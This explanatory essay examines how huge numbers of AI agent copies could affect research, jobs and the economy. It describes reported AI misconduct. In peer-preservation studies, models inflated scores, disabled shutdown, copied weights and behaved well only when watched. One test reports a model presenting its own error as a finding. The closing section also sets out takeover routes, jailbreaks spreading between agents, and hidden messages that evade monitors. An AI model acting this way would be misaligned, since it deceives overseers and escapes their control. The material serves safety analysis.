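AI companies already use a lot of automated labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Until June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

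If an hour of agent work were worth an hour of a researcher's work, total effort would be 4.1 times what the researchers provide alone. With a λ of 0.5 to 0.7, research would then go about 2 to 2.7 times as fast. The true gain could be smaller, because the agents do very little high-level planning and needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed.

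But the agents are improving. OpenAI found that their success rates generally rose between January and July, on both short and longer tasks. Researchers also ask colleagues for technical help less often, and one team has stopped holding its regular help sessions. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic found AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1% in March.

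None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments each in August, but their supply of chips had also grown. Naam contrasts 124 times the tokens per researcher with only 1.6 times the experiments. The extra tokens may have contributed more than the experiment count suggests, because agents also use tokens to write code, fix faults and analyse results, and researchers can learn more from one well-chosen experiment than from ten careless ones. We therefore can't estimate λ from Naam's comparison, though it suggests that tokens are a bad measure of research output.

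OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit on research as agents remove other limits. An accidental test in August supports this. New security rules restricted work on the company's Astra model, and the number of chips assigned to training and testing it fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other work onto about 85% of the freed chips, so they evidently had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on.

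### Research that needs a laboratory

Most AI research happens on computers, but most science also needs physical experiments. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that once new ideas take almost no effort to produce, the money, equipment and people needed to test them will be in short supply. For instance, researchers can already predict millions of new crystal structures by computer, but someone still has to make a crystal to check the prediction.

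Medicine is one of the hardest fields to speed up. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing a drug has doubled about every nine years, despite better computers and faster screening, and one estimate is $2.6 billion. Trials need volunteers, and it takes years to learn whether a treatment for a chronic disease is safe. If a drug takes ten years to develop and trials take up seven of them, even instant design would make the whole process only 1.4 times as fast. More precise treatments could make it harder to recruit enough patients, because fewer people would qualify for each trial.

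Besides designing more drugs, AI can match patients to trials sooner and drop weak candidates before the expensive stages, so that a larger share of trials succeed. Simulations can also filter out bad ideas, but Tomašev and colleagues warn against fully replacing experiments with them. Simulations are only approximations, and agents are good at finding solutions that exploit a simulation's errors.

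Mathematics and theoretical computer science avoid most of these delays, because a computer can check a proof. Recent results in both fields suggest how quickly AI can advance when checking is easy. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) likewise predicts that research in these fields will happen entirely on computers, while other fields will run short of physical evidence and of ways to choose what to test.

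Automated laboratories could make some other fields more like mathematics. In October, Clark reported on SciUniverse, a set of 92 tasks in which AI systems operate a mostly automated laboratory, such as making samples and adapting procedures. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 45.3% of them, at about $41 per task. If such systems become reliable, companies could build more laboratories and run them day and night. Testing a drought-resistant crop would still take at least one growing season, but companies could test many more varieties at once.

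## What would a very large population of AI workers do to the economy?

Few people work in research, so the larger economic question is what happens when copies take on ordinary work such as bookkeeping, contracts and customer service. The answer depends mainly on whether a copy can replace a worker completely or do only part of the job.

### If a copy can replace a worker

A standard formula from the theory of economic growth describes output as:

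output = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

Here K is capital, such as buildings and machines, L is the number of workers, and A is the level of technology. When markets are competitive, the exponents are also shares of income, so in this example 40% goes to owners of capital and 60% to workers. If capital doubles while the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only about 32%, because each worker already has the most useful machines. In the usual theory, investment therefore can't raise living standards forever, and lasting growth has to come from better technology.

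If copies can replace workers, L becomes people plus copies, and a company can add workers by buying chips. The workforce can then grow as fast as the supply of chips. Twice as much capital with twice as many workers produces twice as much output, and the economy can repeat this for as long as it can build more chips, power stations and factories. If capital includes the chips:

growth rate = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out each year

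Suppose an economy invests 30% of its output, produces 50 cents of output a year per dollar of capital, and loses 8% of its capital a year. It would grow 7% a year, compared with about 2% in a typical rich country. If cheaper chips doubled the output from each dollar of capital, it would grow 22% a year. The figures for this economy are invented, and chips become obsolete faster than 8% a year, but the example shows how growth could speed up even if technology stopped improving.

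The next table shows who gets the income if copies double the workforce, starting from an output of 100.

| | No copies | As many copies as people | The same, after other capital doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 151.6 | 200 |
| Human workers | 60 | 45.5 | 60 |
| Owners of chips | 0 | 45.5 | 60 |
| Owners of other capital | 40 | 60.6 | 80 |

At first, twice as many workers share the same buildings and machines, so each adds less and human pay falls by 24%. Once other capital has doubled too, pay recovers, but human workers' share of income is 30%, down from 60%. With ten copies per person and enough other capital to match, total output would rise from 100 to 1,100, and human workers would still get 60, or about 5%.

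Pay could also end up lower than it started. Companies would keep adding copies as long as each earned more than it cost to run, and no employer would pay a person much more than the cost of a copy that did the same work. Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and cost an average of $26.54 per benchmark task, according to Artificial Analysis figures cited in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026). That is about $35 an hour, within the range that skilled office workers earn in rich countries. If the cost of a given ability keeps falling 13-fold a year, then a year later the same hour would cost less than $3.

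People would also gain from cheaper goods, and those who owned shares in chip or AI companies would get some of the new income. But in this model, someone with only labour to sell would get almost none of the growth.

### The tasks that copies can't do

Now suppose that copies can do 70% of the hours in a job and people have to do the rest. If the copies' part takes no time at all, an employee who used to spend ten hours on each piece of work spends three, and so can finish at most 3.3 times as many. In general, if copies do a share s of the work:

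largest possible gain in output = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Long chains of steps limit agent teams in a similar way, but here people do the steps that delay the rest.

| Share of the work copies do | Gain if copies are ten times as fast as people | Gain with unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 70% | 2.7 times | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
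| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

If AI copies can do 70% of the work, going from copies that are ten times as fast as people to an unlimited number of copies raises output by only about a quarter. Raising the share from 70% to 90% triples the maximum output. A company in this position would therefore gain more from copies that can do more kinds of tasks than from more copies of the kind it already has.

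The human tasks also set the price. At $60 an hour, the ten hours of work used to cost $600. With free copies, the work costs $180, all of it for the three human hours, so cheaper chips can't lower the cost further. If people who can do those three hours become scarce and their pay doubles, the cost rises to $360.

Here, more copies can raise human pay, whereas in the simple case they lower it. Each human hour is more valuable because it now completes 3.3 times as much work. Whether workers benefit depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. If they buy five times as much, firms need more people than before, but if they buy only twice as much, firms need about 40% fewer. Pay in an occupation could rise for years as copies take over 50%, 70% and then 90% of the work, then fall quickly when they take over the rest.

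The same thing can happen across a whole economy. The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that a string quartet needs as many musicians as it ever did, but their pay has to keep up with pay in other jobs, so concerts become expensive compared with manufactured goods. Similarly, the things AI makes could become plentiful, and people could end up spending most of their money on whatever still needs a person.

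The limit is strict only if every job needs its tasks in fixed proportions. Firms can often redesign work to use less of whatever is scarce. For example, a company that can't afford more customer interviews might run a hundred cheap trials of its product instead. These changes take time, and some tasks, such as taking legal responsibility for a decision, are hard to eliminate.

It is also hard to predict which tasks will be missing. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho gives the example of preparing for a podcast. If an AI system writes better questions than the hosts, the hard part of the job becomes asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Ho expects such shifts to continue for a surprisingly long time, so forecasts that reduce a job to one or two tasks will predict automation too early.

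Some of the tasks left to people could become harder to staff. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026), a policy paper for G20 ministers, points out that people often develop judgement through entry-level work. If agents take over that work, fewer people may learn to do those remaining tasks.

### How far are current agents from doing whole jobs?

In February 2026, Ho tried to automate three pieces of his own work with AI agents, and the agents failed at all three. One built a web page for an economic model that looked right but gave wrong results. Another invented the footnotes when asked to copy a finished article to Substack. Copying an article takes Ho about two hours and is mostly dull, which supports his view that the tasks people find hard aren't always the ones AI systems fail at.

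Epoch AI turned this into a larger test in October. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get, with one attempt per task and no human help. Epoch judged the results by the standards it sets for its staff.

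*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. The work on every task would still have needed revision or a fresh start if a person had handed it in. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's charts, designed one that was too cluttered to read easily.

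In the November test by Hong, which included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, no model met the employee standard either.

A model that scores 65% can still be far from able to do the job. If a task has ten independent requirements and the model has a 65% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only about 1% of the time. At 95% per requirement it succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example suggests that whole tasks could pass from people to agents rather suddenly after a long period in which agents only helped. This has already happened at Epoch with making basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable one on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work.

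The test is small, covers one research organisation, and measures replacement rather than how useful an agent is to someone who corrects its mistakes. Tests on other kinds of work have had similar results, however. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and people judge whether a paying client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports that agents could complete about one in four real work tasks in a UC Berkeley benchmark. Both results are for models older than the ones Hong tested in November.

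### What has more AI work produced so far?

Programmers have used agents more heavily than most other workers, so they provide the best early evidence. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed didn't rise. This is good evidence that the extra changes weren't simply careless, but weaker evidence that they added value, because developers who have to submit twice as many changes can do so partly by making each one smaller.

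Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads didn't rise to match.

One explanation comes from the missing-task formula. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and every other step towards a release took as long as before, a 30% rise in releases would mean coding had been about 36% of the work. Unlimited coding copies would then raise releases by at most 56%. This is a rough estimate, since the 2.8 comes from the highest figure in the study, a 180% rise, and more activity doesn't always mean faster work. Some of the extra code may have gone into larger releases, or into projects that nobody finished.

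Downloads depend on how much time users have to try new software, and that time has not increased. If a thousand new apps compete for it, the value of the extra releases could be well below 30%.

Office work shows a similar pattern. OpenAI's policy paper cites a randomised experiment with 6,000 knowledge workers, in which generative AI cut the time they spent on email by about three hours a week but made no significant difference to meetings. Employees can speed up their own email, but they can shorten a meeting only if the others agree. The results so far come from organisations that mostly kept their old way of working, and a company built around agents from the start might gain much more.

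### Firms with no human workers

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a well-known case for such companies in a January 2025 essay, which Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) quotes at length. He thinks people who imagine everyone having a very smart assistant underestimate how different the world will look. In his view, the larger advantages come from AI workers being digital, which lets a company copy, merge and scale them.

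Patel's automated firm could copy an excellent AI engineer thousands of times, along with everything the engineer has learned on the job, paying only for the computing power the copies use. In a human company, training others to match one brilliant engineer takes years and often fails. The firm could also copy its managers. Copies of an AI chief executive could read every document and take part in every team's decisions, all with the same aims, whereas a human chief executive sees a small part of what happens in a large company and relies on summaries from several layers of staff. If a whole division worked well, the firm could copy the division.

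Firms can partly avoid the missing-task limit if copies also do the managing, reviewing and planning. No human step inside the firm is then left to slow the others down, and the simple case applies again. If copies replaced only the programmers, the gain would be much smaller. In the software example above, where coding is 36% of the work, replacing every programmer with a copy five times as productive would raise releases by only about 40%.

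One reply to Patel is that an automated firm still has to deal with people outside it, including customers who take weeks to decide, regulators who need evidence, and builders who have to finish a factory. Another is that copies of one manager would share that manager's blind spots, so a mistaken view of the market could affect every division at once.

Competitors could also rent the same model. A great engineer is valuable to a company partly because its rivals can't hire the same person. If every company can rent the same model, that advantage disappears and most of the benefit goes to customers or the model's owner. A company then keeps an edge only from what its copies have learned inside it, so Patel's argument is strongest for companies that have a lot of private knowledge and can train their own models on it.

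A firm first needs an AI worker worth copying. Agents that can't yet meet Epoch's standard for a new employee are far from matching a company's best people on every part of their jobs. A thousand copies of such an agent would also need a lot of checking.

*Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history on the EA Forum, describes a slower path. The first corporations with no human workers appear in 2032, mostly as gimmicks, and aren't very successful. Over the next few years, many companies automate all of their management but keep a human board and human employees for tasks that suit people. People do most physical work until cheap general-purpose robots arrive in the late 2030s. The story isn't evidence, but the order it describes is reasonable. Managers work mainly with information, so AI copies might replace them sooner than workers who stock shelves.

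### Would there be enough work for all the agents?

Companies are already buying the chips, so it matters how soon agents can earn back the cost. Li and Bye estimated how much agents might earn if they ran on the chips shipped through 2027. If only 20% of the computing power served paying customers, at October 2026 prices, yearly revenue would be $2.6 to $5.3 trillion. That equals $26,000 to $53,000 for every knowledge worker in the United States, although the customers would be worldwide. The leading AI developers' revenue has been growing about fivefold a year, faster than that of any company their size in history, but on that trend it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

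If revenue grew fivefold a year, it would take another 7 to 12 months to reach the implied figures. But the number of chips would also keep growing. If the world's computing power grew 3.3-fold a year and each chip could go on earning the same amount, revenue would take roughly two to four years to catch up. That is a long time for companies that borrowed to buy chips, because the chips lose much of their value over the same period.

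The price assumption may matter even more than the number of agents. One reader, Duane McMullen, pointed out that the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling by about half every quarter. After five quarters at that rate, the same agent-hours would bring in only about $80 to $170 billion. This is too pessimistic as a forecast, because part of the fall comes from better software that lets each chip run more copies, and because developers would move their chips to newer models that they could sell for more. But falling prices do mean that the revenue depends on developers continually finding work that customers will pay frontier prices for.

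There is a good case that AI workers won't find enough work, which would leave a glut of agents. If copies can do only part of each job, the number a firm can use depends on how many people are available to direct and check them. A company whose reviewers are already busy gains little from another thousand agents, even at a tenth of the price. Many tasks also aren't worth much. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2, and expect AI's effects to become even more uneven across the economy.

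The case for a shortage starts with the heaviest users. Some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). At 250 working days a year, about 450,000 people spending that much would account for the $2.6 trillion. AI researchers are a poor guide to everyone else, because they can turn computing power directly into better products and their employers may own the model. But even a tenth of that spending would be large for most jobs.

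Typical companies could use much more AI than they do now. OpenAI found that in June 2026 the top tenth of its business customers by AI use produced 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical ones, up from 2.6 times in January. If typical firms caught up, their demand would rise about eightfold. People are also giving AI bigger jobs. Among sampled users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share who had requested work that would take a person more than eight hours rose from almost zero in December 2025 to more than 25% in May 2026. The Codex figure includes requests the agent failed to complete, and OpenAI has an interest in expecting high demand. But both findings fit with token use growing faster than the supply of chips.

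A glut and a shortage of AI workers could exist at the same time. Cheap agents might sit idle for lack of people to direct them, while companies compete for time on the few models that can finish a difficult job alone. Better models could also turn a glut into a shortage within months. If the checking needed for every two hours of an agent's work fell from an hour to a minute, the supply of checkers would no longer limit how many agents companies could use.

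### Many cheap copies or a few expensive ones

The mix of models also affects who benefits. Suppose a piece of work costs $600 when a person does it and $27 when an agent does. If many companies offer equally good agents, competition pushes the price towards $27, and the customer keeps most of the $573 saved. If only one company has a model that can do the work, it can charge $550, and the customer saves $50. Open-weight models make the first outcome more likely, because anyone with chips can sell copies of them.

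Cheap copies also make small jobs worth doing. At $26.54 per task, Fable 5.2 makes sense for checking a merger contract but probably not for answering a shopkeeper's question about a supplier's invoice. A copy that costs 10 cents makes sense for both if it is good enough, and it often is. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Fable 5.2 isn't appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks.

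Those tasks tend to belong to people who can pay. The GDPx benchmark, which Kan and colleagues designed to cover the fields where frontier models are most valuable, includes chip design, finance, law and quantitative trading, but leaves out government and real estate. In some of these fields, firms compete directly. A trading firm with the second-best model may earn nothing from a trade that its rival spots first, even if the rival's model will be cheap in a year. Such a firm also has good reason to pay for speed. Anthropic's fast mode doubles the price of Fable 5.2, which is expensive for a small business but easily worth it for a company racing to fix a security flaw.

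OpenAI's policy paper warns that if only the largest institutions can afford the most capable agents, AI could deepen the advantages they already have. OpenAI would gain from the subsidised access it recommends, but the concern is reasonable. Even cheap copies wouldn't entirely remove those advantages. OpenAI attributes the gap between its heaviest and typical business users partly to better data, tools and training, and to changes in how firms organise their work. A small company can rent the same copies as a large one within minutes, but it may need years to build the records and working methods that make them productive.

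## What dangers come with large numbers of copies, and what could contain them?

When a company finds a fault in its model, the same fault may be in a million copies already at work, so the company cannot solve the problem as an employer might, by dismissing one bad employee. Nobody can watch that many copies closely, and they may affect one another in ways that no test of a single copy would reveal. In the most extreme scenario, the copies take control from people altogether.

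### Could copies overpower people by numbers alone?

Karnofsky's Cold Takes post, which gave the estimate of several hundred million copies, argues that AI systems no smarter than people would be enough for an AI takeover, though stories of takeover usually feature a far more intelligent machine. Whoever trained such a system could run over 100 times as many copies as there are people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money for more hardware and grow into the billions. Karnofsky compares them to a hostile population on another planet that can reach Earth only through the internet. People would have good reason to fear such a population even if its members were no smarter than humans.

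People could try to switch off the servers. Karnofsky expects the copies to prepare for this by looking for a "headquarters", meaning servers and property that people can't easily shut down. Human allies could rent these in their own names. Copies might also exploit security holes so that a company's screens showed normal work while its servers did something else. Meanwhile most copies would behave well, as most rebels do before a revolution, and people would keep giving them more responsibility.

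Karnofsky's argument assumes that AI systems turn against people together, and he leaves the reasons why they might to other posts. How much the argument should worry us depends on how plausible this assumption and a few others are.

The copies would first need a shared aim. They have the same weights, so if training produced a harmful aim, every copy would probably have it. But copies with the same aim can still be rivals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes two agents that each want a prize only one can win from two teammates who win or lose together. If every copy wants to keep its own session running, the copies compete for the same chips. They are natural allies only if they all want the same outcome in the world, whichever copy brings it about. Each copy's own instructions and context may also make its aims diverge from the others'.

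The copies would also need secrecy, which gets harder as their number grows. If each of a million copies had a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of revealing the plan, there would be ten leaks a day on average. Karnofsky says little about how the copies would coordinate, beyond suggesting in a footnote that they could open email accounts and write to each other.

Identical copies might need fewer messages than human plotters, though. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument from decision theory that an agent facing a very similar opponent should cooperate and expect cooperation in return, because the opponent will probably make the same choice. Copies might settle a simple choice this way, such as whether to report one another, without communicating. They would still need to communicate to agree on a detailed plan, but a leak helps only if people recognise it, and they may mistake one copy's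 proposal to rebel for an isolated fault.

Resources are a bigger obstacle than Karnofsky's post suggests. He imagines a large population of copies in a small, possibly underground space. Estimates for chips shipped through 2027 assume one to four frontier agents per chip, so 100,000 copies would need 25,000 to 100,000 chips. At 2 kilowatts per chip, they would draw 50 to 200 megawatts, which is hard to hide. The obstacle shrinks as models become cheaper to run, and it disappears if the copies secretly use a company's own servers. Until they had capable robots, the copies would still depend on people to repair the hardware and supply the electricity.

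A common objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so people would have AI systems on their side and no single group of copies could defeat everyone else. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if AI systems collectively have different goals from people and are willing to work together. That is true, but it is much less certain that models trained separately by rival companies would share an aim than that copies of one model would. By Epoch AI's estimates, even the best-equipped developer had only about 11 to 15% of the AI computing power running at the end of 2025, so a revolt confined to one company's copies would begin at a large disadvantage.

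AI systems that can stop dangerous ones matter because the number of developers keeps growing. A commenter on the EA Forum post *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* notes that every new advanced system must either avoid catastrophic misalignment or face existing systems that can stop it. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of producing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. Whether this led to disaster would depend on how far the other systems could be trusted to fight it, and on whether attacking is easier than defending.

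Running only a few copies wouldn't necessarily be safer. Karnofsky points out that a world with few copies would have a lot of unused computing power, and a copy that escaped could rent or break into some of it to run more copies of itself. The danger depends as much on the available hardware as on the number of copies already running.

The argument shows that AI systems could threaten civilisation without being superintelligent, but not that a revolt is likely. It depends most on the premise that the systems would share an aim, and researchers have begun to test parts of that premise.

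### Do AI systems protect one another?

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether a model would protect another AI system without being asked. The researchers gave the model an ordinary job, such as grading another agent's work or moving files off a server that was about to close. Doing the job honestly would lead to the other agent's shutdown or the loss of its weights. In one version, a financial report showed steady losses and deserved a C, the grade that triggered a shutdown. In another, the model was told to move only files updated in 2025 or later, and the other agent's weights dated from 2024.

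All eight models in the study, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, protected the other agent at least some of the time. They inflated its scores, turned off the shutdown mechanism, behaved honestly only when they expected monitoring, or copied its weights to another server. They did this more often if the other agent had cooperated before, and the highest rate was 99%. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt didn't mention protecting anyone (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). The models learned about their relationship with the other agent from documents they came across while working.

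*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a 2026 replication, repeated the parts of the original study that had the clearest results, using five of its eight models. It used 50 runs for each combination of model, task and history. The history was a record of past collaboration with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. In most of the tasks, models again did more to protect agents with better records. The size of the effect is less certain. Results for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. With 50 runs, chance alone can move a rate near 50% by about 14 points in either direction.

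The replication then replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, there was no significant difference in how often they protected the human and the AI system. This counts against the idea that models are loyal to other AI systems in particular. But a company that wants one model to supervise another still has a problem if the supervisor hides bad results, whatever the reason.

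Training may change the form of this behaviour more than the amount. The replication tested an open model, OLMo-3-7B, at three points late in its training. The total rate of misbehaviour hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.5% and then 15.1%. But the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate of behaving well only under monitoring rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A developer who tested only for copied weights would have concluded that training had mostly fixed the problem. This is one small model, so the pattern may not hold for larger ones.

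These experiments varied the history between two agents, so they don't isolate the effect of having the same weights. An experiment by Vallinder and Hughes comes closer, because it compared populations that each ran on one model. Agents repeatedly chose whether to give something up in order to cooperate, and later generations could inherit the strategies that had worked. Hammond and colleagues report that populations of Claude cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time throughout, while GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini populations were often below 60%. Sharing weights evidently doesn't guarantee cooperation, at least among these 2024 models. How well copies work together seems to depend on how their developer trained them.

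In 2026, up to 700 of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack Hugging Face, according to The Irish Times' *Report finds 700 ‘rogue’ OpenAI agents worked together on hack* (2026).

### One flaw in every copy

A population of copies can cause serious harm without any shared aim if its members fail at the same time. Suppose an agent makes a disastrous mistake on one day in 1,000. If a million agents fail independently, about 1,000 fail every day, and a company can plan for this as a bank plans for bad loans. If one fault makes them all fail together, there are no failures on 999 days out of 1,000 and a million on the other day. The average number of failures is the same, but when all the agents fail at once, none are left working to deal with the damage.

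Real faults are usually somewhere in between, because copies receive different inputs and a fault needs a trigger, which an attacker can supply. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, and if it works on one copy, it will probably work on the others. According to Masnick (2026), a jailbreak led the Trump administration to put export controls on Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic then shut down access to both models.

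Some attacks can also spread from agent to agent. Hammond and colleagues describe research by Gu and colleagues in which one specially altered image set off a jailbreak that spread through a network of up to a million agents through their routine interactions. The number of steps needed to reach the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. If the number of compromised agents doubled each round, reaching a million would take 20 rounds, and reaching ten million would take only three or four more.

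Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models, because few organisations can afford to train the best ones. Even different models may share faults, since their training data overlaps. A customer who uses three models from three companies therefore has some protection against a shared flaw, but probably less than if the models' flaws were unrelated.

Having the same weights everywhere also makes a model much easier to repair or stop, because a company that hosts the model can correct or halt every copy at once. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, it didn't have to find the individual copies.

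Developers can find a flaw before it does much damage by releasing a new model gradually, because many copies running at once reveal rare faults quickly. If a fault appears about once in 10,000 agent-days, running 10,000 agents for a day has a 63% chance of revealing it, and running them for a week is almost certain to. But gradual release works badly against a weakness that an attacker has found and is saving for later.

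None of this applies to an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so copies with a known flaw may remain in use for years. If users fine-tune their copies enough, one attack may no longer work on all of them. This protects the population as a whole but doesn't help users whose copies still have the flaw.

### Failures between agents that each work properly

Groups of agents can also fail when no single agent is faulty. Hammond and colleagues classify these failures by the agents' goals and how people intend them to behave. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals do worse than they could have by cooperating. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them to compete or to check one another.

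In a driving simulation of miscoordination, researchers trained one model on American rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which drivers move left. When the two shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 cases, even though each followed its own rules correctly. Models without the special training failed in only 2 of 40. Copies of one model would be less likely to have this problem, a benefit of uniformity to weigh against the risk of shared flaws.

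Agents can come into conflict even when each serves its user faithfully. An assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town and later cancel all but one, which suits its user but harms everyone else. If a million people had such assistants, restaurant reservations would become useless. In a benchmark called GovSim, groups of agents share a resource such as a lake full of fish, and each agent gains from taking more. Of the 15 models tested, even the best avoided exhausting the resource only 54% of the time. In another study that Hammond and colleagues cite, AI agents ran eight imaginary countries. All five models tested showed some escalation, even when conditions started out neutral and peaceful options were available.

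Programs can collude without a secret agreement or an instruction to do so. In 2017, many German petrol stations adopted pricing software that adjusted to competitors' prices. Their margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all markets with competition, which suggests that the programs had learned to avoid price wars. These programs were far simpler than current AI agents.

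Language models can also hide messages in ordinary text. Motwani and colleagues had one model send another a secret while an equally capable model monitored their messages. GPT-2 couldn't do it, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time, and GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time. The models succeeded more often when the sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the monitor lacked. They weren't specially trained to hide messages, and much stronger models now exist. Reading agents' messages to each other is therefore an imperfect way to detect a plot.

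Many plans for controlling AI depend on one model checking another. If the checker is a copy of the model it checks, the two may be able to exchange hidden messages more easily than different models could. A checker that cooperates with the model it checks is worse than having no checker, because people will trust the result.

Small errors can also add up as agents pass work along. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they asked it ten factual questions about the original article. It answered about 96% correctly at first and under 60% by the eighth rewrite. That is a loss of about 6% of the remaining correct answers per rewrite, which a test of one rewrite could easily miss. Newer models would probably lose less, but agents now pass along instructions as well as facts, and small changes at every step can turn one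 instruction into another.

### Are weaker copies safer?

A weaker copy can do less damage alone, and people can follow its work more easily, but weaker models don't necessarily behave better. In the replication's tests of five Qwen models, with between 2 billion and 397 billion weights, smaller models tended to protect other agents contrary to instructions more often, although the trend wasn't smooth. *Peer preservation in LLMs* suggests that small models may apply their safety training less reliably, or take the forbidden action without any harmful purpose. It also suggests that larger models may be better at noticing that they are in a test, which would make their good results misleading.

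Weaker models are also cheaper, and often anyone can download them, which makes them attractive for crimes that depend on many attempts. If an agent breaks into one target in 2,000 and each attempt costs 50 cents, a successful break-in costs $1,000 on average. Weak copies often can't tell which of their many attempts at a problem is right, but an attacker can easily tell whether a break-in worked. Hammond and colleagues warn that coercion and extortion could become cheaper and more widespread if AI systems get better at attacking computers and defences don't keep up.

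Political manipulation may also depend more on the number of AI copies than on how capable each one is, since one convincing comment takes little skill to write. *The New Influence War*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, summarises a paper in *Science* that warns of "malicious AI swarms". These could join online communities, imitate how their members behave, and keep adjusting their messages to what works. Thousands of accounts that seem independent can make a fringe opinion look common, which a single skilled writer cannot do.

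Cheap, weak copies also help defenders. Companies can use them for routine security work, such as finding machines that need updates and searching their own code for known types of flaw. In the short run, though, cheap copies probably favour attackers, because an attacker needs only one machine that the defenders missed, and many organisations will be slow to use copies for defence.

Researchers can also use weaker systems to study stronger ones. Hammond and colleagues suggest simulating large populations of strong models, which would cost too much to run, with small models fine-tuned to behave like them. Tomašev and colleagues think weaker models may also be able to supervise stronger ones directly, though this is not yet well understood. A weak supervisor is less likely to share the stronger model's faults, but more likely to miss a subtle trick. Using several supervisors from different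 model families would further reduce the risk of shared faults, but they could still miss subtle tricks.

### Four layers of protection

*Distributional AGI Safety* gives the most detailed plan for governing large numbers of agents. Tomašev and colleagues developed it in case general capability first arises in a network of agents, but most of it would also apply to copies of one model. The plan has four layers of protection: rules for the market in which agents trade, safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole system, and outside regulation.

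Under the market rules, agents would work in a controlled environment, separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. They could affect the outside world only through a few monitored channels, and people would approve important actions. Small fees would discourage agents from flooding the system with requests. An agent that adds text to a shared database might pay a high fee if 95% of the text repeats existing content, because repetition makes searches slower and less accurate for every other agent. If activity rose suspiciously fast, automatic "circuit breakers" would slow some agents down or pause the whole market, as stock exchanges suspend trading in a crash.

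The market is valuable because agents can affect the real world, but every opening that lets them do so is a possible escape route. The paper calls this basic difficulty the leakage problem. Human approval could also fail if agents made too many requests. If 10,000 agents each requested one approval an hour and a reviewer needed a minute for each, the company would need 167 reviewers at all times. Most would probably start approving requests without reading them.

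Safety checks also take computing power and time, so careful agents would cost more than careless ones and might lose customers to them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge higher prices. This could work where the customer bears the harm from a bad agent, but less well where strangers bear it, since the customer then has little reason to pay extra.

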